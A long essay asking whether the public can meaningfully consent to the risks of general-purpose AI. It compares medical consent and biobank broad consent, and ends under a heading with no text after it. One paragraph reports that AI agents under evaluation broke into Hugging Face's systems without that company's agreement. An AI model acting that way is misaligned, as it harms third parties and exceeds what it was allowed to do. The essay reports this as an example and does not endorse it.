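# Can the public meaningfully consent to the risks of general-purpose AI?

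## What consent does, and who bears the risks of general-purpose AI

People can use a general-purpose AI model for many different tasks, including tasks its developers did not plan for. One model may draft letters, write software, sort job applications and answer questions about a rash. The risks range from fraud to large-scale accidents, and they affect both users and people who have never heard of the model. In medicine, anyone who wants to expose a person to a serious risk normally has to get that person's consent first. It is an open question whether developers of general-purpose AI have a similar duty to the public, and whether a public of many millions could give its consent.

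By 10 November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, had launched *Do not accept*, a website that presents the dangers of AI as if they were terms of service. Each item begins with "You accept". *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks". This complaint does not depend on MIRI's forecast, since someone who thinks the danger is small can still object that nobody asked the public.

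Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that "No one voted for this", referring to the race to replace human labour (Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, made the milder request that people who depend on schools, employers and public agencies have a voice when those bodies decide where AI belongs. Having a voice, having a vote and giving agreement are different things, so a company could consult every school in a country without getting anyone's agreement.

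### What makes consent valid

Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd calls this power the "moral magic" of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the act a fixed structure, in which one person consents to another's doing something to them, under a certain description. A man who agrees to an examination for testicular cancer turns what would have been battery into ordinary care. Even a medically safe examination would wrong him without his agreement, so the wrong cannot lie only in the harm.

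A patient's consent works only under certain conditions. The patient must be competent to make the decision; if he is not, the authority passes to his earlier directive or to a proxy. The physician must disclose what she proposes to do and why, along with the main risks and the alternatives. He must also understand what she tells him, which he may not if she explains everything in obscure Latin. Finally, he must be free to refuse, so his consent counts for little if he has good reason to fear that refusing will harm his later care.

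Philosophers disagree about how strictly to read the third condition. Some hold that a patient who had a fair chance to understand, but did not take it, has still consented. Courts have also differed over whether doctors must disclose what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know.

Valid consent does not require complete knowledge. Bioethicists generally think people can give informed consent to a treatment even when nobody yet knows its side effects because the science is young. So a developer's failure to foresee everything a model might do does not by itself rule out valid consent. However, a volunteer in an early drug trial is told the trial's purpose and method, and she can leave.

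Not every intrusion needs consent. A physician may look at a mole on a patient's cheek from across her desk without asking permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for requiring robust consent grows with an intervention's risk, impact and controversy, the privacy of the body part it affects, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. On most of these criteria, the case looks strong for an AI company that is racing its rivals under light supervision with a product whose value people dispute. It is weaker on bodily privacy, because most of what AI does to people doesn't involve touching them, and intuitions about consent are firmest for bodily intrusion.

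### Two jobs for consent

People arguing about AI easily confuse two things that consent might achieve. One is to justify a risk to the person who bears it. If a climber knows the route, hires a guide anyway, and has a fall that no guide could have prevented, she cannot complain that the guide exposed her to danger. Her consent waives only her own complaint, and no one else could have waived it for her.

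Consent might also confer legitimacy, meaning that a decision or institution is entitled to settle a matter for everyone it affects, including those who disagree. A government that changes the traffic rules may shift accident rates on a large scale, but hardly anyone thinks it needs each pedestrian's consent. It needs only the right to decide. Some political theories also base that right on consent, but of a different kind, since a voter cannot take back her vote after the election the way a patient can withdraw consent before surgery.

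According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tacit consent that followers of John Locke cite to justify governments would not suffice for most medical studies. If a single principle governed both, either tacit consent would fail to legitimise governments, or it would also legitimise experiments on people who had merely kept quiet. Neither result is attractive, and it is easier to conclude that consent serves a different purpose in medicine than in government.

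Individual consent and public authorization cannot replace each other. If every subscriber to a chatbot agreed to its risks with full understanding, the company would have justified those risks only to its subscribers. If a parliament licensed the chatbot after open debate, a man later ruined by a fraudster who used it would still not have agreed to the risk, though he would have a weaker case for saying that parliament had no right to make the decision.

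Individual consent also protects people poorly against some risks. In studies of anonymised health records, for example, the main danger is a breach of data security. Few patients can assess that danger, so asking each of them for consent adds little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends legal and technical safeguards for such studies, with a democratic decision about whatever risk remains. Much of the risk from general-purpose AI is similarly hard for individuals to assess. Hardly anyone can judge from a consent form how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack.

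### What consent is not

People put up with many things they never permitted. In medicine, consent requires some outward expression, even if only holding out an arm for an injection, and resignation is not enough. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, describes the public being told to get on board with AI "or be left in the dust". Someone who gives in to that message has accepted AI in one sense but has not authorised anything. Choosing among options may not amount to consent either. Daly recalls that she could choose which news stories to read without knowing why she had been shown them.

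Trust is an attitude, and a person can have it without giving permission for anything. A doctor still needs permission from a patient who trusts her, and a patient can give permission without trusting her. Some philosophers, including Onora O'Neill, defend informed consent partly because it helps restore trust, but this can't be the whole justification, because a violation that nobody discovered would still wrong the patient without damaging anyone's trust. A poll in which most people said they trusted AI companies would therefore not amount to consent.

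In a consultation, people give their views, but whoever asked for them still makes the decision. Consent differs in that a refusal is binding, as when a patient refuses treatment and the physician has to stop. Clicking "I do not accept" on MIRI's site records a protest but does not stop anyone, which is MIRI's point.

People can give real consent to the use of their data, but that consent doesn't extend to the risks of the model trained on it. An illustrator who licenses her drawings for training, for a fee, has agreed to that use of the drawings, but not to the risk that the finished model helps a stranger empty her bank account. Her neighbour faces the same risk, even though the model was trained on none of the neighbour's data.

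### Why deployment is open-ended

A physician can tell a patient what she is about to do, but a developer that deploys a general-purpose model cannot say in the same way how it will be used. Deployment means putting the model to use outside the developer's own tests, whether through public release, sale to other businesses or use inside the company. In each case the list of uses stays open, unlike that of a medicine, whose leaflet names the conditions it treats.

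A model's capabilities can also change after release, as users find new ways of instructing it, programmers connect it to tools, and people sometimes strip out its safeguards. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage from the European Union's AI Act that links society-wide risks to a model's access to tools, its release strategy and the potential for removing its guardrails. The passage adds that such risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model".

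A hospital can buy scheduling software from a vendor that rents a model from a developer, without the nurse or the patient knowing that the model is there. The Act includes this kind of spread in its definition of systemic risk, which covers harm that can travel "at scale across the value chain", meaning the line of firms between the developer and the finished product.

A developer seeking the public's consent might have to disclose a wide range of risks. Uuk and colleagues selected 86 documents from a pool of 1,781 and identified 13 categories of society-wide risk, including economic disruption, warfare, loss of control over AI systems and the erosion of democracy, along with 50 sources of such risk. They recorded what scholars discuss without judging how plausible it was, so the count shows only the breadth of concern. That breadth is already a problem for consent, since medical consent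 forms can become too long to understand even though they cover a single procedure.

Like general-purpose AI, electricity had uses that nobody listed in advance, and it spread without anyone asking individuals for signed consent. Biobanks, which store tissue and data, do often ask donors to permit uses that cannot yet be named. Donors give broad consent, a single agreement to a range of future research within stated purposes and under stated oversight.

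### Users, and everyone else

Users are the easiest people to ask for consent to the risks of an AI system, because they see terms when they open an account and can close it later. Other people are subject to users' decisions, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a model or a pupil whose teacher marks work with one. These people did not choose the system, but the employer or teacher who did could ask for their consent.

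A third party is anyone exposed to the effects of an AI system who neither built it nor chose to use it. The applicant and the pupil are third parties, and so are people with no link to the user, such as a grandmother who gets a phone call from a fraudster imitating her grandson. No one could have known beforehand to ask for her consent, and requiring developers to get everyone's consent would give each person on earth a veto. Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, lists other people AI affects besides its users, including those who mine the raw materials, moderate the output or live near the data centres.

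The same person can be both a user and a third party. A woman who pays for a chatbot is a user of her own account and a third party to everyone else's. When she signed up, she hardly agreed to the ways strangers use theirs.

General-purpose AI can harm third parties before it becomes a product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their inquiry for the evaluator METR. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Asking for consent at public launch would therefore have been too late.

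*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT researchers and others, provides the fullest evidence on how experts see the spread of exposure. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists rate anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only in areas they knew.

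On a five-point scale of vulnerability, AI users and "affected stakeholders" received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks, while developers of general-purpose AI typically received 3 to 4. The order reversed for responsibility. Developers received 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most, while affected stakeholders received 2 to 3. One panellist wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

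MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, defines "affected stakeholders" as "Entities indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs", which puts the rejected applicant and the defrauded grandmother in the same group. The ratings therefore cannot show whether people with some link to a user are better placed than people with none. The responsibility scores are also partly moral judgements, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so more data would not settle them.

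The panel also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, it was 21.5%, falling to 12% if organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even with those precautions, the average estimate for every risk was at least 5%.

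These figures need some discounting. A loss of more than 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic, which is far less severe than the extinction MIRI has in mind. The panellists were specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. In earlier research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters did. But even if the estimates were cut by a factor of ten, most people would expect to be asked about the remaining chance of catastrophe.

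The gap between those who bear a risk and those who control it also exists outside AI. MIT points to aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is the most vulnerable and engineers, manufacturers and regulators carry the responsibility. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge the gap in those industries, but the equivalents for AI are "nascent or absent". None of these measures is a form of consent. A family living under a flight path has not agreed to the risk, yet few people think that each passing aircraft wrongs them, largely because a regulator with the standing to do so decides what may fly. Part of the public's grievance about AI may therefore be about missing rules, which a government could introduce without obtaining anyone's consent.

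## How biobanks ask for consent to research not yet conceived

Biobanks store donors' blood, tissue and personal information so that researchers can use them for many years. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 in England, Scotland and Wales. They gave samples, answered questions about their lives and allowed the organisation to follow their medical records, as Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe in *The research relationship*. Accredited researchers around the world can now apply to use the data. Neither the participants nor the staff who collected their samples could have listed all the studies that would later use them.

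Medical researchers have traditionally asked for specific consent, which covers one described study, procedure or use. In *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) explain why this works badly in a biobank. Researchers may use the same samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, the samples last for decades, and donors join before anyone has thought of most of the projects. Contacting every donor each time would take money away from research. If some donors refused or had moved away, the remaining samples might no longer represent the original group, which would bias the results.

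Frequent requests can also make consent worse. Donors who keep getting letters may drop out, or they may start consenting to each new study without reading what it involves. Most biobanks therefore ask only once, when the donor joins.

### One blood sample, three uses

Suppose a woman gives blood to a biobank that exists for health research and has a committee to review every application. When she donates, a nurse describes a heart disease study that will use her sample within months. Eight years later, the committee approves another team's request to use the sample to study dementia. A few years after that, a company asks for it to improve a consumer ancestry test.

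If the woman gave specific consent, she agreed only to the heart study. The dementia team would have to write to her, explain its plans, and get her agreement before using her sample. Broad consent would let the dementia team go ahead without contacting her, because the study falls within the biobank's stated purpose and has the committee's approval. It would not cover the ancestry test, which isn't health research. Blanket consent covers any future use, so the company could have the sample too.

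Writers on biobanks use the terms "broad consent" and "blanket consent" inconsistently. Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues (2017), in *‘It is an entrustment’*, define broad consent as covering any future research under appropriate governance, so only the oversight distinguishes it from blanket consent. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, find no common standard for where broad consent ends and unrestricted consent begins. According to *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, informants in Malaysian biobanking said they used broad consent but described something closer to blanket consent. Manson (2019), in *The ethics of biobanking*, wonders whether people would have felt differently about broad consent if it had been called "restricted consent".

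Whatever a biobank calls its consent, donors have in practice given blanket consent if it allows "health research" and its committee never turns anyone down. Some biobanks offer tiers, so that a donor can agree to cancer research but refuse commercial research, although Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that few projects fall neatly into such categories. Dynamic consent and meta-consent go further by letting donors revise their choices or decide how often they are asked.

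### The argument that broad consent is uninformed

The main argument against broad consent has three premises, one of which usually goes unstated:

1. Consent is valid only if the person who gives it is adequately informed.
2. To be adequately informed about research, a person has to know about the particular study.
3. When a donor joins a biobank, nobody knows about most of the particular studies that will use her sample.
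4. So the consent she gives on joining is not valid for those studies.

Hardly anyone disputes that consent must be informed, and biobanks cannot know which future studies will use their samples. The premise that needs defending is that informed consent requires knowing the specific study, and there is a reasonable case for it. A donor who knows what a study is for can compare its aims with her own values and decide whether to support it. Wiertz and Boldt trace this defence of specific consent to the legal scholars Timothy Caulfield and Jane Kaye. Unlike a volunteer in an early drug trial, who knows what the trial is for, a biobank donor knows only the general purpose of the collection.

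Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, considers four arguments for making an exception to allow broad consent and finds them all flawed. Supporters argue that biobank research has high benefits and low risks, and that broad consent respects autonomy and is consistent with current practice. Hofmann also argues that the usual safeguards (secure data, a right to withdraw and ethical review) would either rule out all research or fail to deal with the important problems.

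He is right at least that some of these arguments don't address whether broad consent is valid. High benefits and low risks might justify using samples without valid consent, but they can't make consent valid. Biobanks already ask for broad consent, but that doesn't show that doing so is acceptable. Only the claim about autonomy bears on whether donors have really agreed, and it needs its own argument.

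Caulfield also has an objection that would hold even if donors were perfectly well informed when they signed. He and his co-authors, quoted by Manson, hold that patients have a "continuing right to control" information about their health and that broad consent leaves them no meaningful way to use it. After signing, donors have no say over individual studies and can only withdraw altogether.

Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, recalls another objection, from the philosophers Heather Widdows and Emma Bullock. A donor's DNA reveals information about her relatives, who have not consented. The objection applies to both broad and specific consent, because her relatives still have no say if she approves each study separately.

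### Letting someone else choose

In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) argue that donors can consent without knowing about the particular study, and they call the opposing view "the fallacy of specific consent". People often let others choose for them without losing any autonomy that matters. A diner can ask a friend to order for her without knowing what she will eat, but she needs to know how he will choose, for example whether he remembers that she is a vegetarian and whether he wants to please her or to save money.

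Sheehan and colleagues also mention marriage, a commitment to a future that neither spouse can foresee. It shows that a person can knowingly agree to something open-ended, though it isn't really delegation, since neither spouse hands the decisions over to the other. If Sheehan and colleagues are right, a donor needs to know who will decide which studies go ahead, what values will guide them and what they hope to achieve. A biobank can tell her all of this when she joins.

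The diner's request is plainly valid, so consent doesn't always require knowing the particular outcome. It doesn't follow that any actual broad consent is valid. The diner knows her friend, only one meal is at stake, and she can send the dish back. A donor probably knows nobody on the biobank's committee, the arrangement may outlast her, and she can't withdraw her data from a finished study. She can still delegate, but she needs to know much more about the people she is delegating to.

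Sheehan and colleagues also think that researchers and their overseers, rather than donors, should decide what choices donors get. They compare a donor to an airline passenger, who decides whether to fly but can't redirect the plane once it has begun to taxi. This comparison weakens their case, because passengers know where the plane is going. Their comparison with a volunteer on an overseas aid programme is better. The organisers need to rely on her staying, and she can reasonably agree to stay without knowing everything the work will involve.

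If donors are delegating, they are agreeing to a way of making decisions. *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*, an editorial by Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015), makes this point. On this view, the biobank should tell donors how it governs the collection and what risks and benefits come with that. Unlike the restaurant example, this reply accepts that donors must know what they are agreeing to, but it holds that the relevant information is available. A biobank can describe who sits on its committee, what they may approve and how a donor can leave, even though nobody can describe a dementia study that a team will design in eight years.

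According to *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, a donor who gives broad consent hands control to a governing group, so she needs to deliberate as well as receive information. The reply also works only where the governance is definite enough to describe. A donor who is told only that "an ethics committee will review it" learns little about what research the committee will allow.

For *A blank check or a global public good?*, Miranda Montoya, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 members of nine ethics committees in Colombia, which has no national guidance on broad consent. Most disliked leaving open what the data would be used for and who would use it. They suggested that setting out the governance in advance would ease only some of these worries.

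Tindana and colleagues accept broad consent only if the institution has made a genuine effort to be trustworthy and to build well-founded trust with local people. Drawing on research in Kilifi, Kenya, and Navrongo, Ghana, they describe donors as entrusting their samples to a research institution. An institution that holds samples in trust has duties to the donors and their communities, unlike someone who receives a gift and can do as he likes with it. Donors may not be able to tell from a consent form whether a committee does its job, even if the form describes the committee accurately.

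### Control, and consent that is "deep"

In reply to Caulfield's complaint about control, Manson accepts that donors have a right to control their samples and personal information, just as the owner of a camera may lend it for a weekend and forbid its use in the rain. But someone with a right may also choose to limit how she will exercise it. Suppose a friend asks to borrow her car on Sunday to visit a sick relative, and tells her that he will make no other plans if she agrees. By agreeing, she commits herself not to change her mind in a way that would leave him stranded. The friend does nothing wrong in asking, and neither does a biobank that asks for lasting permission from people who are free to refuse.

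Manson points out that specific consent doesn't give people full control either. If a study involves taking four blood samples, a participant who wants to give only two has to accept the researchers' terms or leave.

Manson shows that broad consent need not violate a right to control. He doesn't claim to show that it is informed, and his reply does not refute any of the three premises of the argument that it isn't. The car loan is also an easy case, since it lasts a day and the owner knows what it is for. A donor gives up much more, because she loses control for decades over uses nobody can list, so it matters much more whether she understood what she was giving up. The answer to Caulfield therefore leads back to the dispute about information.

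Mikkelsen and colleagues approach that dispute by asking what the information is for. Participants in a treadmill study might injure themselves, so they need to hear about that study. Once a biobank has a sample, the physical risks to the donor are minimal. The remaining dangers are that someone leaks or steals her private information, or that researchers use the sample for something she thinks is wrong. Both depend more on the biobank's policies than on the details of any one project. She would learn almost nothing about the security of the biobank's computers from a full description of the dementia study.

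Mikkelsen and colleagues, like Sheehan and colleagues, dispute the premise that a donor has to know about the particular study. Their argument is stronger in one respect, because it explains why such details would do little to help a donor protect herself. The restaurant example shows only that people can sometimes do without details.

Wiertz and Boldt object that this treats self-determination as if it were only a way to avoid harm. A donor may also care which research she supports, even if none of it could hurt her. This is a fair objection to the point about computer security, but Mikkelsen and colleagues do count violations of a donor's values among the hazards. Partly for that reason, they think broad consent is best only if it is also "deep", meaning that the biobank combines it with strong ethical review and continuous communication with donors. A donor who keeps hearing about the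 research can leave when a study offends her, but she can keep her sample out of that study only if the biobank announces it before it starts.

### The Havasupai samples

Researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, for research on diabetes. The consent covered any "behavioral/medical" research. Members of the tribe were offended and angry when they later discovered that researchers had also used the samples to look for genetic causes of schizophrenia. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) describe the case in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*.

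Schizophrenia is a medical condition, so on a literal reading the researchers stayed within the scope of the consent. But the donors thought they were giving blood only for diabetes research, and the broad wording on the form did not change that. The case counts heavily against broad consent when an institution relies on the most generous reading of its own wording. It counts less against delegation, because people who think they are agreeing to research on one disease don't know that they are delegating anything.

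De Vries and colleagues note that the Havasupai would arguably have come to no harm if they had never found out how their blood was used. They describe the tribe's stake as a "non-welfare interest", a moral, religious or cultural concern about how others use a donation. Rules that protect donors only from injury and loss of privacy do not address such concerns. Removing names from samples does not address them either, because a donor can object to a line of research even if no one can trace the blood to her.

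Parents in Texas objected because researchers had used their newborns' blood spots without their knowledge or consent, so the dispute was about the lack of any consent rather than its scope. Their lawsuit led to the destruction of more than five million samples.

### What donors accept and what they object to

De Vries and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,599 American adults in June 2014, about 60% of those they contacted, to find out how common such objections are. Respondents read about an imaginary biobank that would ask for consent once. A committee would check that each study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. De Vries and colleagues call this blanket consent, but the committee's conditions make it closer to broad consent.

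At first, 68% of respondents were willing to donate for any research the biobank allowed. The researchers then asked whether they would still be willing if the biobank might use their samples in seven kinds of potentially controversial research. Willingness fell to 49.5% for research to develop safer and more effective abortion methods, 55.2% for research leading to patents and company profits, and 58.1% for a search for genes that make people violent. It fell to 56.5% for research on vaccines against biological weapons, when told that this might require the government to develop such weapons. About 64% were still willing if the research involved growing human organs in pigs or studying the evolution of ethnic groups, and stem cell research made no significant difference.

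Of the 1,083 people who were willing at the start, 762 (70.4%) were unwilling in at least one of the seven cases. Respondents had just read that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs, which may have prompted some to object. Even so, most of the original 68% had agreed to a range of research that included something they would have refused.

The survey shows that donors need to know what kinds of research the biobank might approve, but not that they need a description of every study. The restaurant argument implies the same, because a vegetarian should find out whether her friend might order meat.

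The same respondents also judged five consent policies. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) report the results in *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*:

| Policy | Found it unacceptable | Called it the worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| One open-ended consent | 44% | 38% |
| The same, with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28% | 4% |
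| The same, with easy access to information about current projects and an option to withdraw | 29% | 6% |
| The same, with a list of types of research that donors can exclude | 35% | 7% |
| A new consent for each study | 43% | 45% |

About as many people called plain open-ended consent the worst policy as called study-by-study consent the worst, and far fewer chose any of the compromises. The simplest compromise, adding a one-sentence warning to open-ended consent, did as well as any other and cut the share who found open-ended consent unacceptable from 44% to 28%. Respondents who called open-ended consent the worst policy objected to an average of 3.6 of the seven kinds of research, compared with 2.1 among those who called study-by-study consent the worst.

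The descriptions may have steered respondents away from study-by-study consent. Respondents read that it would be expensive and could make many studies impossible, while the description of open-ended consent mentioned no drawbacks for research.

Interviews give a better idea of why people hesitate. For *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 members and nine representatives of German patient organisations, most of which dealt with chronic or rare diseases. Twelve of the 22 said something in favour of broad consent, often because they wanted to give something back or help research into a neglected disease. But as the interviews went on, many of them turned out to favour sharing data while doubting broad consent itself.

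They objected to the lack of a stated research purpose and to how long the consent would last, which in Europe can be up to 30 years. One representative feared that within five years AI might be able to identify patients from data that seem anonymous today, and wanted biobanks to renew broad consent every five years. Most interviewees wanted to know what the research was for before agreeing to it.

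The sample is small, and all its members already had experience with patient registries, so these interviews can't show how common such views are. But they are a reason for some caution about earlier German questionnaires, which found strong support for broad consent, because someone who ticks "yes" can't add the conditions she would mention in a conversation.

### What the rules allow

Most rules permit broad consent under conditions. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, an ethical statement on health databases and biobanks, accepts consent to multiple and indefinite uses if donors have adequate information, including the collection's purpose, its risks, who may have access and how it is governed. This comes close to consent for governance. Since a 2018 revision, US federal research rules have allowed broad consent for later research on identifiable samples and data. According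 to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, an ethics board usually checks that each new use is within what participants agreed to.

Wiertz and Boldt report that scholars disagree about whether broad consent meets the standard for consent in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Researchers may not need broad consent to meet that standard, because the GDPR also allows them to process sensitive data on grounds of public interest or scientific research. Wiertz and Boldt warn that when researchers rely on those grounds, people lose the chance to compare the purposes of the research with their own values and adopt those purposes as their own.

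### UK Biobank's old consents and new uses

UK Biobank asks people to consent to taking part, but under the UK's version of the GDPR it processes their data mainly on the basis of "legitimate interests" and public interest rather than consent. Barn points out that participants could easily believe their consent is what legally permits the research. Whatever the law requires, UK Biobank has promised to ask for further consent to anything its existing consents don't cover, so it still has to work out what they cover.

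UK Biobank's participants agreed to let it use their medical records, which for some include physical tissue, such as a biopsy kept by a hospital laboratory. UK Biobank recently asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether it could have access to that tissue, some 15 years after participants had signed. The authority answered that consent should ensure people are not surprised by how researchers use their contributions. Only about half of the respondents to an internal survey had realised that their records might contain tissue, and the consent form did not mention it. The authority therefore thought that UK Biobank might need new consent, which would have meant contacting half a million people.

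Thompson and colleagues, working for UK Biobank's ethics advisory committee, ran 12 focus groups with 94 participants between November 2022 and August 2023. Participants supported access to the tissue, including those who had never thought about it, and did not want another consent form. They saw research decisions as UK Biobank's responsibility. One said, "leave it up to them, it's their job." Some had forgotten what they originally signed and weren't bothered.

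The participants' comments fit Sheehan and colleagues' account of delegation. They also suggest that the regulator's test of surprise can give the wrong answer, since a person may be surprised by a use and still welcome it. But the people in these groups had volunteered twice, first for the biobank and then for the discussion. Biobank participants who had come to distrust the organisation would have been less likely to turn up. All but four of those who took part were white, and a member of UK Biobank's staff attended every session.

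Using tissue for health research is also an easy case, because it serves the purpose people signed up for. Barn considers harder ones. UK Biobank told participants that its purpose was to support research into preventing, diagnosing and treating illness and promoting health, and its leaflets described companies as looking for new treatments. It has since given insurance companies access to its data, along with 23andMe, which sold genetic tests directly to consumers. UK Biobank had stated in a leaflet that insurers would not receive any individual's information. Some people took this to mean that insurers would get no data at all, and learning otherwise caused a public outcry.

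UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health-related research by approved researchers of all kinds, including commercial ones, and that assessing disease risk more accurately is in the public interest. Barn argues that either insurers' research falls outside the stated purpose, and UK Biobank has broken the terms of the consent, or it falls inside, and participants may not have understood the purpose well enough to consent to it. They could have asked for more information, but hardly anyone would think to ask about insurers after reading about new treatments.

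Barn argues from documents and the public reaction and did not survey participants, so it is uncertain how many would object. But the problem resembles the one in the Havasupai case. In both, an institution relied on the broad meaning of a phrase that donors may have read narrowly. UK Biobank could have avoided much of this problem by naming insurers in the leaflet. Some people who responded to an early consultation had raised concerns about insurance research.

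Some uses would have been hard to prevent even with a better leaflet. In 2015 a researcher gained access to UK Biobank data to study the genetics of traits including height and cognitive ability. He later co-founded a company that screens embryos for couples having fertility treatment. It now screens only for disease risk, but another firm with access to the data, Heliospect Genomics, has claimed that its methods could produce a gain of more than six IQ points. A committee can turn down an application, but it can't control what people do with published results, so consent to governance gives donors little protection against such uses.

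A biobank's governance can also change after participants consent. UK Biobank once had an independent Ethics and Governance Council, which critics already thought had too little power, and has since replaced it with a committee of its own board. If participants consented to governance rather than to particular studies, a change like this affects their consent more directly than a new study would. Sheehan and colleagues themselves list policy changes among the special circumstances in which a biobank might have to ask donors for consent again.

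## Explicit consent from each person, and the problem of the veto

Biobank donors at least get a consent form to sign, but most people who bear the risks of general-purpose AI do not. The simplest complaint each of them can make is that nobody may expose her to a serious risk unless she agrees to it. On this view, neither a majority's approval nor a large benefit to other people can replace her permission.

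Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates this claim with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no, of course. Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

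Häggström sees three differences between the taxi driver's case and Altman's. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model leads to catastrophe. The stakes are also far larger with the model, which might do much more good than saving five minutes but might kill eight billion people rather than four. Finally, the taxi driver asked his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks each difference makes Altman's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's.

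Only the last one clearly does. An unknown probability may turn out to be much lower than 1%, although not knowing it gives a developer reason to investigate before acting, and Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers. Larger benefits count in favour of a risk. For example, a passenger having a heart attack on the way to hospital might tell the driver to jump. So the comparison of stakes supports Häggström's argument only if the possible harm grows much more than the benefit, as he believes it does. But a driver who jumped without asking would wrong his passengers even if the car landed safely. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and everyone's survival doesn't show that the company was entitled to take the risk.

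Consent looks easy in the taxi, though, because there are three passengers, the driver can ask them all in a few seconds, and a refusal means a delay of five minutes.

### One refusal is enough

Suppose a developer asked everyone on earth to consent to a release, and only one person in a million refused. Out of eight billion people, about 8,000 would refuse, and if each person has a veto, one refusal is enough to stop the release. Unanimity is also unlikely in much smaller groups. If a project affects 500 villagers, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that they all agree is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

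The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent fails when a project affects people as a group. As Häggström recounts the dilemma, giving everyone affected a veto would in effect forbid large projects and stop the technological progress that has made the world richer, but without a veto, some people will bear a risk they haven't agreed to. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement without a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

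The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that medicine also gives a single non-expert a veto. This works because a patient's refusal mainly affects her own treatment, and other patients can still have the operation. A developer that releases a model to the world can't shield the 8,000 people who said no from its risks. It can refuse them accounts, but a fraudster with an account could still use the model to defraud them by telephone.

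Another of Hansson's reasons was that a company often can't tell exactly who belongs to the affected group. For a risk of global catastrophe, the group is easy to define because it includes everybody. But about two billion of those people are children under 15, most of whom are not competent to consent, and more than a hundred million people are born each year, so even unanimous consent would soon be out of date.

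The reason Hansson considered most important is that a request for consent presents people with a finished proposal. They can accept or reject it, but they can't help work out the alternatives. Someone who would have accepted a model that couldn't imitate voices, or the same model after another year of testing, has to refuse the version on offer.

He left room for individual consent between a company and its customers or employees, and some uses of AI fit. A clinic can ask a patient before using software to draft her notes, and the doctor can type them if the patient says no. An employer can offer job applicants a human reader. Individual consent can work for a population of any size if each refusal can be honoured without changing what happens to everyone else. Many everyday uses of AI meet that condition, but the risks of fraud, cyberattacks and loss of control do not.

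For those risks, a defender of the individual claim could accept Hansson's dilemma and choose the veto. A surgeon who can't reach a patient to ask about a cosmetic operation must leave it undone, and perhaps AI developers are in the same position. One reply is that a veto also imposes risks. If a model would have helped find a cure, the people who die waiting for it never agreed to the delay. Requiring everyone's permission to act but not to wait favours the status quo, which suits the healthy better than the sick. Still, many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to help, and they could keep the veto on that ground. The bigger difficulty is that a right strong enough to stop AI companies seems to stop everyone else as well.

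### The problem of paralysis

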